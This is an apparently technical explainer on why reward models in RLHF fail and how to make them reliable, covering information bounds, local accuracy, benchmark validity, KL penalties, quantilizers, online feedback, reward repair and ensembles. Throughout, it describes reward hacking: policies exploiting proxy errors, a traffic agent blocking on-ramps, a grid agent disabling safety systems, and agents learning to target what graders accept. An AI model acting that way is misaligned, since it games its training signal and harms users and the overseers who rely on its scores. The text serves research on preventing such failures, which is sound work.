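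Identifying a safe outcome in one group takes about 10 bits, since log₂(1,000) is 9.97. Doing so in half the groups takes an average of 5 bits per group. The developer needs one bit fewer per group because any half will do, which leaves 4 bits per group and 4 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, which needs a new safe option for each case in which the earlier options are unattainable.

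The bound therefore depends much more on attainability than on how rare safe outcomes are. If the baseline were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, D would rise only from 4 to 14 bits.

### How strong the assumptions are

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one is safe reveals nothing about the others. To see how much this matters, imagine a chatbot that receives one of a million equally likely prompts, and treat each pair of a prompt and a response as an outcome. The policy can write any response but can't choose the prompt, so no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The minimum is then 4 million bits, or 4 bits per prompt. But a reward model would need that much only if it had to learn about every prompt from scratch, and real reward models do far better than chance on prompts they have never seen. (Falling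 short here would also be harmless by the paper's standard, because a chatbot that writes random text is no better.)

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalization. It divides outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is the highest attainability of any whole group. If "accurate and polite answers" were such a group, the chatbot could reach it on any prompt, so its attainability would be 1 and the minimum would drop to 4 bits.

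They argue that generalization is unlikely to help the coding agent this much. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. The agent can then reach either every outcome in the group or none of them, so reaching some outcome in the group is no easier than reaching a particular one.

The minimum of 4 million bits applies to the least favorable case. If each outcome in a group instead has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a group of 1,000 contains an attainable outcome in about one case in 1,000, and the minimum falls to 4,000 bits. A group of a million contains one in 63% of cases, and the minimum is about 6 bits. The paper does not measure where real tasks lie between these extremes.

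A competent agent running a power grid could almost certainly achieve a year without a blackout, because an enormous number of outcomes fit that description. But those outcomes aren't equally good, since in some of them the agent has disabled the safety systems. Dividing them into groups small enough to separate the good years from the dangerous ones makes each group harder for the agent to reach. How much information a reward model needs therefore depends on whether there are broad groups of outcomes that are also uniformly good. Such groups are probably easier for people to name for a chatbot than for a power grid.

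Marklund and colleagues also suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Terabytes seem like too much for picking out a safe outcome, which takes far less information than describing one in full unless almost no outcomes are safe. If one in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough to pick one out.

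Another assumption, that people's preferences are unrelated to what is attainable, is doubtful because those preferences developed in the world people live in. Leaving the grid alone, for example, is easy and fairly good. The gap between the two baselines matters too. If optimizing an arbitrary objective typically led to a value of 0.4 instead of nearly zero, D would be 0.03 bits instead of 4, and a million-fold attainability factor would require only about 29,000 bits.

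The theorem also describes an agent that optimizes its proxy completely, with no later correction from people. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which isn't explicitly optimizing anything. They leave open whether such a system might still behave as if it were optimizing something.

If the assumptions fail, the proof no longer applies, but the danger may remain. In the grant example, one small error ruined the result even though there was enough information overall. Having enough bits also doesn't guarantee safety. For example, four million bits about people's taste in poetry would satisfy the bound in the second row of the table but would not help with the grid.

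### What pretraining already supplies

The bound applies to the finished reward model, whatever the source of its information. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text about what people want, regret, praise and forbid. A terabyte of text contains 8 trillion bits before compression. Much of that is repetitive or unrelated to preferences, but comparison labels don't have to supply all the information.

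A reward model's size also limits how much information about preferences it can hold. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter holds 128 billion bits, and a 70-billion-parameter model holds about 1.1 trillion. Either could easily hold 4 billion bits, but not the 4 trillion in the table's last row, however good its training data.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that pretraining has largely solved the problem of writing down what people value. He distinguishes three things: an AI system that understands human values, an explicit function that returns how good an outcome is, and a system that is motivated to pursue good outcomes. A system with only the first might lie about what it knows or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to the second, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and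 get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He says such a function is basically what a developer needs for a good reward model.

A commenter summarized this as a very short message that points to human values: call the language model and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted the summary. The message can be short without conflicting with the theorem because the language model holds the rest of the information. In experiments by Clymer and colleagues, a handful of training comparisons could completely change how a reward model generalized. This makes sense if the comparisons mostly select among things the language model has already learned, but it also means that a few misleading comparisons can select the wrong thing.

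Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is an equally short message, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model can judge every step with the full context.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people's judgments. He thinks the hard part is getting those judgments into the system's own preferences. According to a further comment, this is harder because training corrects false beliefs, which lead to bad predictions, whereas a system with the wrong goals can predict just as well. This objection applies more to optimism about AI safety in general than to Barnett's claim about reward models. A reward model only needs to give the right scores, which doesn't require it to care about anything, and developers can penalize wrong scores directly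 in training.

Nate Soares, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a more relevant objection. Barnett had assumed that ordinary people can pick out concepts worth optimizing for. Soares denied this, at least for concepts in a form a superintelligent optimizer could use safely. People judge outcomes they can picture, and most text describes such outcomes, but an optimizer can reach outcomes nobody has described. Another commenter imagined a policy that reads a paper containing harmful text that its reward model happens to score highly. If the policy's goal is a high score, it will write that text, even if the reward model is excellent almost everywhere else.

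Barnett concedes much of this. He expects that optimizing a human-level description of values to the extreme might produce "weird bugs", and says superintelligent systems would need better oversight. He also doesn't dispute the fragility argument, which holds that an AI system that shared every human value except the objection to murder could still be catastrophic. His claim is mainly about systems at roughly human level, where he thinks his general strategy has a better than even chance of working. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that the ease of aligning GPT-4 doesn't immediately imply that smarter systems will be easy to align.

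Developers have since adopted part of this approach in generative reward models such as DeepSeek's. But pretrained knowledge hasn't removed the errors that policies can exploit during optimization. Gao and colleagues' reward models also started as pretrained language models, and policies still exploited them.

A commenter on Barnett's essay argues against the largest figures in the table. Yudkowsky has traced human values to evolution, and if the genome determines them, they can't be more complex than the genome, which holds roughly 6 billion bits. A perfect proxy would then need no more than that, so a minimum of 4 trillion bits would be wrong, as would the assumption that rewards are independent. Culture and experience also shape what people want, so the true figure could exceed 6 billion. But a person's judgments all come from one finite brain, so they can't be independent across an unlimited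 number of outcomes.

### Weak optimization with little information

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If the developer can convey any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy within that limit does better than V₀ when optimized at some strength. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies perform better than others in practice, because otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

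The agent optimizes with a KL penalty, starting from an even mixture of those policies. Each policy's new probability is then proportional to its starting probability times e^(λ × expected proxy reward), where β is the strength of the penalty and λ = 1/β is the strength of optimization. Raising λ slightly above 0 increases the true reward if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated across the starting policies, even weakly. The proof uses a proxy with this property, made by scaling down the true reward and adding independent noise.

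A small example shows why the gain doesn't last. Half the starting policies have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. Almost all the others have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. One policy in a million exploits an error in the proxy and has a true value of 0 but a proxy reward of 10.

| Strength λ | Probability of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
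| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.005 |

The proxy is the same in every row. It ranks almost every pair of policies correctly and helps until λ is a little above 1, after which the exploit very quickly dominates. Gao and colleagues measured a similar but more gradual rise and fall in language models.

Goldilocks' Law shows that a helpful proxy exists, but not that a developer's actual reward model is one, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. It also doesn't identify the right λ, and a developer can't find it by watching the proxy reward, which keeps rising. Marklund and colleagues point to the KL penalty and early stopping as practical ways to limit optimization, but acknowledge that both also limit how much good a system can do. If Aouad and colleagues' scaling law is right, more data raises the achievable gain only slowly.

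### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score a system's actions directly, which Marklund and colleagues call deontological. The standard example is training a model to imitate what people do. Suppose the grid agent's objective is to make the changes a careful engineer would make. Loosening the safety limits would score badly even if it reduced outages, because careful engineers don't do that.

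The theorem's contingency plan exists because the agent searches all the outcomes it can attain and takes the one with the highest score. An agent that imitates people doesn't run that search. Its developer still has to convey a lot of information about what engineers do in many situations, but the theorem sets no minimum for that information, and a small mistake doesn't give the agent a reason to seek out strange outcomes. But pure imitation can't cure a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

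Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective from current industrial AI development. That seems too broad, because language models learn to imitate text before any reinforcement learning, and the paper's definition excludes imitation from the theorem. Later training often mixes objectives that score actions with objectives that score outcomes. A reward model that reads only a chatbot's response scores the policy's actions, while a reward for passing tests at the end of a long coding task scores an outcome. A KL penalty adds a score for actions in either case, since it penalizes behavior that the reference policy would rarely produce.

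Scoring actions can still go wrong, because a model trained to score actions makes errors, and reinforcement learning against it can produce an agent that exploits them. An agent could also take a hundred steps that each look reasonable but together cause a blackout. The theorem applies most directly to agents that developers reward for the outcomes of long tasks, with few limits on how they achieve them.

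## Does a reward model have to be accurate everywhere?

A reward model does not have to be accurate everywhere. It can be badly wrong about an output without doing any harm, as long as optimization never makes that output common. The millions of bits in Marklund and colleagues' theorem are a minimum for an agent that searches every outcome it can reach. Ordinary training starts from a policy that already favors some outputs and shifts probability between them in small steps, so in principle the reward model only has to be right about the outputs the policy is likely to produce during training. But nobody knows in advance which outputs those will be, and longer training adds more of them.

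### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues worked out which errors matter by studying where probability goes during training. Their setting has one prompt, a finite list of possible outputs, and rewards between −1 and 1. Each output y has a fixed list of features φ(y), and the policy's parameters θ give each feature a weight:

π(y) = e^(φ(y)·θ) / Σ over z of e^(φ(z)·θ)

This is a linear softmax policy, and φ(y)·θ is the output's logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the average proxy reward in vanishingly small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples. If no two outputs share features and every feature list has length 1, the logit of y changes at the rate

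π(y) × ( reward of y − the policy's current average reward )

Training makes an output more likely when it scores above average, and its probability rises faster the more often the policy already produces it. The effect of an error in the reward model therefore depends on both the output's score and how often the policy produces it.

| Error in the reward model | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Scores a bad output above the best one | Harmful: training can settle on the bad output |
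| Scores a bad but common output above average, though below the best | Harmful: training can stall on it for a long time |
| Gives an output the wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the output is one of the best: it loses probability anyway |
| Gives the wrong score to an output that the policy almost never produces | Benign: training hardly responds to it |
| Scores a mediocre but common output too low | Beneficial: training doesn't stall on it |

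The last row is the surprising one. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 92%, and many bad outputs, worth −1 each, share the other 7%. The average reward is 0.676. The best and mediocre outputs are both above average, but the mediocre one's logit rises about 35 times as fast because the policy produces it so often, and the best output's probability falls at first. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre output at −1, the average drops to −0.98, the mediocre output's probability starts to fall, and the best output's probability rises from the beginning.

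Shang and colleagues prove that this mistake can save any amount of training time if the best output is rare enough, but the relative saving they prove grows slowly. If the best output starts with probability p, training takes at least a time proportional to p^(−14/13) with the correct rewards and at most a time proportional to 1/p with the mistaken ones. Making the best output ten trillion times rarer increases the ratio between these bounds only tenfold. The mistake can also slow training when the two outputs have very similar features, because rewarding the mediocre one then helps the policy find the best one.

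Something similar happened when the researchers trained a real language model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, in the same response. When one constraint was much easier than the other and each earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. When it earned a reward only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest, presumably because it too rarely produced a response that satisfied both.

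### How long rare errors stay harmless

The case for local accuracy relies most on the fourth row of the table, and here Shang and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a certain set of outputs. Training on the proxy up to time T gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward if the initial policy gives that set a total probability of at most

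2ε / ( Δ · e^(10B²T) )

Here Δ is the largest error, B is the length of the longest feature list, and ε is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 means that the probabilities the two policies give to any group of outputs differ by at most one percentage point. When B is 1 and Δ is 2, its largest possible value, the limit is 0.01 × e^(−10T).

| Training time T | Largest probability the affected outputs may start with |
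|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 10 million |
| 2 | 2 in 100 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 10^15 |

Three units of time is very little training. When outputs share no features, a logit can rise by at most 0.5 per unit of time, so by time 3 an output's odds against one whose logit hasn't changed have grown at most 4.5-fold. Each further unit divides the limit by about 22,000, so a guarantee covering a full training run would require probabilities too small to have any practical meaning.

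The bound is only a sufficient condition, though, and rare errors can stay harmless for much longer than it guarantees. If outputs share no features, the reward for an output that starts with a probability of one in a million raises that probability so slowly that its odds would take roughly 300,000 units of time to triple.

Real networks do share features between outputs, so rewarding one output can make a similar one more likely, even if the policy had almost never produced it. For example, rewarding a flattering answer about someone's poem can make the policy more likely to flatter someone's plan to stop taking medication. The setting also caps rewards at 1, which excludes the heavy-tailed errors that can lead training to favor even a one-in-a-trillion output.

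### Accuracy weighted by harm

If some errors are harmless, a test of reward models shouldn't count them. Shang and colleagues define a harm-aware accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training would make that response less likely anyway. Another version gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the policy is likely to write. Both measures need samples or probabilities from the policy, so the same reward model can get different scores for different policies.

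To test these measures, the researchers trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models and measured true reward with a separate gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. So errors on improbable responses, which are the errors most clearly harmless in theory, were apparently not the main reason plain accuracy predicts so poorly.

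For each measure, the table shows what a developer would lose by picking the top-ranked reward model, as a share of the largest gain that any of the 13 models produced. The figures are calculated from the published averages.

| Policy | Plain accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Plain accuracy, *RewardBench 2* prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 0% | 28% |
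| Llama 3.2 1B | 18% | 0% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy finds the best one for both Llama policies but does worse than choosing by plain accuracy for OLMo. Four policies are too few to settle much, but for all four, the worst choice comes from using accuracy on prompts that the policy didn't train on.

The results for a small InternLM reward model in this experiment are a good argument against relying on any single accuracy figure. The model ranked 83% of the pairs from the training prompts correctly. Training OLMo with it raised true reward by 0.28, the best result among the 13 reward models. But training the 1-billion-parameter Llama with it lowered true reward by 1.95, and training Qwen with it lowered true reward by 0.97, while each of the other 12 reward models raised Qwen's by at least 2. The model's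 scores for any given response were the same in every run, but the policies wrote different responses.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Ordinary benchmarks predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on the benchmark also produced larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. Scores on *RewardBench 2* also predicted best-of-n results well, but the paper warns against choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning by score alone, because the policy's model family also matters.

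This makes sense if local accuracy is what matters. Best-of-n with a modest n stays close to the original policy's responses, which resemble those in benchmarks. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its original responses.

Published correlations between reward models' benchmark scores and results after reinforcement learning range from negative to strong. In 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) optimized an 8-billion-parameter policy against each of 17 reward models. Scores on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on CARE, the paper's own benchmark, explained more than 60%. Ma and colleagues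 report that their personalized benchmark tracks results after best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning better than other benchmarks do.

New benchmarks keep predicting well in the papers that introduce them, which is a little suspicious because their makers choose the policies and final tests as well as the questions. A benchmark will predict best when all of these resemble each other. When Shang and colleagues used the prompts from *RewardBench 2* with their own policies and gold labels, accuracy on those prompts correlated negatively with the gain in true reward. That doesn't make the benchmark useless, but its predictions will probably weaken as a developer's policy and prompts differ more from the ones its makers used.

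Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a possible reason why reward models with nearly equal scores can lead to opposite results. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy against two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily under both, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of coding, science and general tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

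The researchers then checked the judges' reasons. In their example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its reason is that the reply has bullet points. On one benchmark, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge that favors bullet points can choose correctly on the benchmark's pairs and still overrate a policy that has learned to put bullet points everywhere.

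A comparison of two judges is weak evidence, since they differ in other ways too, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided what matched them. But another result from Lai and colleagues fits the explanation above. When they trained Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, and the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons rose from 40% to 47%.

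### A proxy that only has to correlate

A developer who accepts that a reward model is only locally accurate can try to keep the policy where the model is accurate. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, requires only that the proxy reward correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Elsewhere, the proxy can be wrong by any amount.

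One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy that optimizes speed without restraint blocks the on-ramps, so cars on the highway go faster and cars on the ramps never move. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation did not reveal the problem.

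The main theorem limits the damage. If r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ), where χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

Here p and q are the shares of time that the new policy and the reference policy spend on each combination of situation and action. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations.

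The penalty grows quickly when a policy adopts behavior that was rare under the reference policy. Suppose it spends 1% of its time on something that the reference policy did once in a million steps. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100, so the proxy gain must exceed 6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. If the reference policy never did it, there is no guarantee, because the true reward in situations that the reference policy never visits can be arbitrarily low without changing the correlation, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

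The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* compare penalties on two kinds of policy change. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in the same situation. The alternative also compares how often they reach each situation. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| True reward | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 |
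| Proxy optimized without a penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 |
| Best penalty that includes situations | −1.2 | −10.2 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less each time barely changes the choice of action, so the KL penalty on actions stays small, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. An agent on any long task can drift like this. A chatbot that writes one response and stops can't, and in that case the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

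These results somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires the correlation, which a developer can only estimate. The approach also needs a decent reference policy.

Errors confined to a few situations can be corrected without changing the whole reward model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that changing the reward for only a few transitions between situations may be enough to restore good behavior. In its method, people compare what a policy trained on the proxy reward does with what a reference policy does, so the new labels apply to behavior that optimization actually produced.

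### Sampling from the top instead of maximizing

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes a different way to limit optimization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider safe, such as those a careful employee might take. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top 1%, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Every action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it can grow by a factor of at most 100, however wrong the proxy is. If the base distribution leads to a disaster once in 10 million tries, the quantilizer leads to one at most once in 100,000.

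Best-of-100 sampling has the same cap, but its outputs average the 99.0th percentile of the proxy, compared with 99.5 for the quantilizer. No method with that cap can get a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer already puts as much probability as the cap allows on the highest-scoring actions.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the base distribution leads to disaster once in 1,000 tries, the cap allows disaster as often as once in 10. Long tasks weaken the guarantee if the system quantilizes each step separately. With three steps, a particular sequence can become up to a million times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but then the base distribution has to contain good whole plans. The cap also limits successes, so a good plan that the base distribution produces once in a billion tries comes up at most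 once in 10 million.

### Whether a trained policy pursues its reward

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner questions whether a policy will search for the reward model's errors. In common forms of reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The training strengthens habits such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot might later understand that the button causes its training, but nothing has trained it to seek button presses.

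If Turner is right, a score that is far too high for an output that never came up in training has no effect on the policy, because the policy doesn't use the reward model after training. The proxy-maximizing agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorem would then be a poor description of a trained network.

Even so, part of the danger remains. A policy can exploit a reward model without having a high score as its goal, as Gao and colleagues' policies presumably did. Turner's argument also doesn't cover best-of-n, where the reward model still selects outputs after training.

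Turner's argument is harder to apply to long-horizon agents. An agent trained on thousands of long tasks, each with a different grader, might learn to work out what each grader will accept and plan towards it, because this helps with every task. Training would strengthen this habit like any other useful one. The agent would then look for high-scoring outcomes in new situations, including ones where the grader had never been tested. Turner's argument shows that this doesn't happen automatically, but it could still happen, and experiments such as OpenAI's test with synthetic documents about what a grader rewards are needed to measure how often.

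### The optimistic case and rare situations

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2023) make a broader case for optimism in *AI Is Easy to Control*. Developers can inspect and change every parameter of a network, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network at once, so it tends to remove parts that don't help with the training task, including any used for secret planning. Belrose and Pope also argue that human values can't be very complicated, because children learn them within a few years. The text that models train on is full of these values, so a model should learn them early, before it is capable enough to be dangerous.

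On this view, a reward model doesn't have to describe what people want in every situation, because it only has to steer a policy whose behavior is already roughly right.

The most serious objection concerns rare, high-stakes inputs. Gradient descent corrects behavior in proportion to how often it appears in training, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million conversations. A training run with a million conversations has about a 90% chance of never including it, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would encounter it about ten times daily. Under Shang and colleagues' bound, wrong scores for outputs that the policy almost never produces do little harm because training hardly responds to them, but this also means that correct scores for those outputs have little effect on the policy.

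Local accuracy is also less useful when a policy is meant to find new outcomes. A developer may want a treatment that no doctor has tried, or a chip design unlike any existing one, which the reference policy would rarely produce. A strong penalty or a quantilizer would make the policy less likely to find it. With a weak penalty, the reward model has to score designs unlike any that people have compared, and a brilliant design and a subtly dangerous one may be equally far from its training data.

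## What would make a reward model reliable across domains?

To stay accurate on outputs unlike those people have compared, a reward model needs new comparisons of the policy's current outputs, a warning when a score is very uncertain, human judgments good enough to learn from, and tests strict enough for the potential harm. Researchers have measured some progress, mostly in experiments where a program replaces the human judges.

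### Fresh comparisons of the policy's outputs

People can correct a reward model's mistake about an exploit only if they see the exploit. In online RLHF, the developer therefore repeatedly trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far, trains the policy against it, and asks people to compare the updated policy's new responses. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), this loop has proved effective in real systems, including Claude and the Llama models.

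*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured how many comparisons the loop can save. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy at Google DeepMind on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. The offline version compared only responses from the original policy. In the online version, the reward model and the policy both changed after every 64 comparisons, and each new comparison used the latest policy's responses. Another version also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used that estimate to choose which responses to compare. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the offline version achieved with 200,000.

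The researchers expect a million comparisons collected this way to be as useful as a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation, because they had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, and a billion is 5,000 times that number.

Online training can also be unstable, and earlier methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In these methods, the training signal for a response is p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats its rival. If p is 0.8 for one response, that response gets +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to both signals. With a constant of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25, so training encourages the preferred response slightly more than it discourages the other. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

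A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, made every choice in this experiment and judged the final policies. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with no fatigue or change in standards. The experiment therefore shows how few choices it takes to train one reward model to imitate another. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the experiment did not test whether the tenfold saving holds in domains outside that collection.

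### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Asking people to compare two random responses to the same prompt can waste their time, because the responses may be almost identical or one may be obviously better. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 version of RLHF trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead selects pairs with nearly equal scores, and gives a guarantee on how many labels its method needs for a given problem.

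The Bradley-Terry formula supports the preference for near-ties. The information one comparison gives about the score gap between two responses is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. This product is 0.25 when the gap is 0, 0.10 when it is 2, and 0.018 when it is 4. A comparison of two equally good responses is about 14 times as informative about the gap as one with a gap of 4, where the outcome is nearly certain.

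But the developer doesn't know the real gap and has to use the reward model's estimate. Suppose the model scores a dangerous response 4 points above a good one. A rule that selects near-ties would skip this pair, although its label might be the most useful in the dataset. Selecting pairs on which several reward models disagree would catch the mistake if at least one of them scored the pair differently. If they all make the same mistake, neither rule would catch it, so it makes sense to spend part of the labeling budget on pairs chosen at random or by people looking for exploits.

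### Repairing a faulty reward

A developer who already has a mostly sound reward may only need to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction:

new reward = original reward + correction

In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, people compare its behavior with a reference policy's, and the developer refits the correction.

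When a human comparison contradicts the original reward, the correction can raise one score or lower the other. Suppose the original reward gives 10 to a traffic policy that blocks the on-ramp and 6 to ordinary human driving, but people prefer the human driving. The method favors lowering the 10 over raising the 6, because most known cases of reward hacking involve scores that are too high. It also discourages changes on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. Both tendencies weaken with each round, so further comparisons can override them. Without them, the corrected reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's mediocre actions, and results were worse and less stable.

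The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In all four, the final policy did better than the reference policy, and no alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, did better with the same number of comparisons. The repair worked well even when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network, presumably because people only need something to contrast with the exploit.

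One of the two guarantees the paper proves covers a version of the method that explores more deliberately. That version's total shortfall from the best policy grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the average shortfall per round. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the value of a run is a weighted sum of known features. The researchers couldn't use this version in their experiments because the calculation it needs is intractable for complex rewards.

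The other guarantee, for the simpler version, is that if a round of corrections leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, this is because people have already compared the two policies directly, and the corrected reward fits their answers. If the reference policy were better, the corrected reward would score it higher, and training would have changed the current policy. The proof assumes that labels contain no noise, that they reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible choices, and that people compare every run the two policies can produce. The experiments instead used noisy labels that a program generated from each run's total true reward.

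The guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy is also weak when that policy is poor. And in the glucose task, the policy eventually got worse when the researchers trained it on the repaired reward for longer than they had while correcting that reward.

### Recognizing unfamiliar responses

New comparisons can't help until someone collects them, so a developer also needs to know which current scores to distrust. LeVine and colleagues, whose translation experiment showed how accuracy falls on unfamiliar text, adapted a detector called the energy score from image and text classification:

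energy = − log( e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) )

The detector assumes that a reward model gives higher scores to material resembling its training data, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar pair. It uses only the model's outputs, so a developer can use it without access to the model's internal activations.

The table shows how well the energy score separated translated text from English. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar pair has higher energy than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column uses the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar pairs.

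| What was translated | AUROC | Unfamiliar pairs accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

With translated responses, the detector missed about seven in ten unfamiliar pairs. If unfamiliar pairs were rare, most of its warnings would also be false alarms. Among 10,000 pairs, of which 100 had unfamiliar responses, it would flag about 29 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one warning in 18 would be correct.

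The energy score has a more basic weakness as protection against reward hacking. A familiar pair of responses with scores of 1 and 0 has an energy of −1.3. If a policy finds a nonsensical response that scores 8, and its rival scores 0, the energy is −8.0. The detector would classify the exploit as extremely familiar because its high score lowers the energy. The absolute level of scores on a prompt is also arbitrary, so two familiar answers could get low scores and therefore high energy.

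### When several reward models disagree

Another warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. A developer can average the models' scores, or score pessimistically by also subtracting a measure of their disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even a simple ensemble reduced the problems they had seen with single reward models.

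The example below has three reward models and measures disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores.

| Response | Three scores | Average | Average minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 16, 4, 4 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Averaging alone would still rank the first exploit above the good answer, but the pessimistic score ranks it far below. The second exploit ranks above the good answer under both methods. Subtracting disagreement even increases its lead from 2 points to 3, because the models all give it the same score.

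Adding more models can't fix this. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an individual part with variance v². The average of k models then has an error variance of

s² + v²/k

As k grows, the second term, which is the individual part, disappears, while the first term, the shared part, stays the same. Disagreement reveals only the individual part, so it doesn't reveal bias in the training comparisons, which belongs to the shared part.

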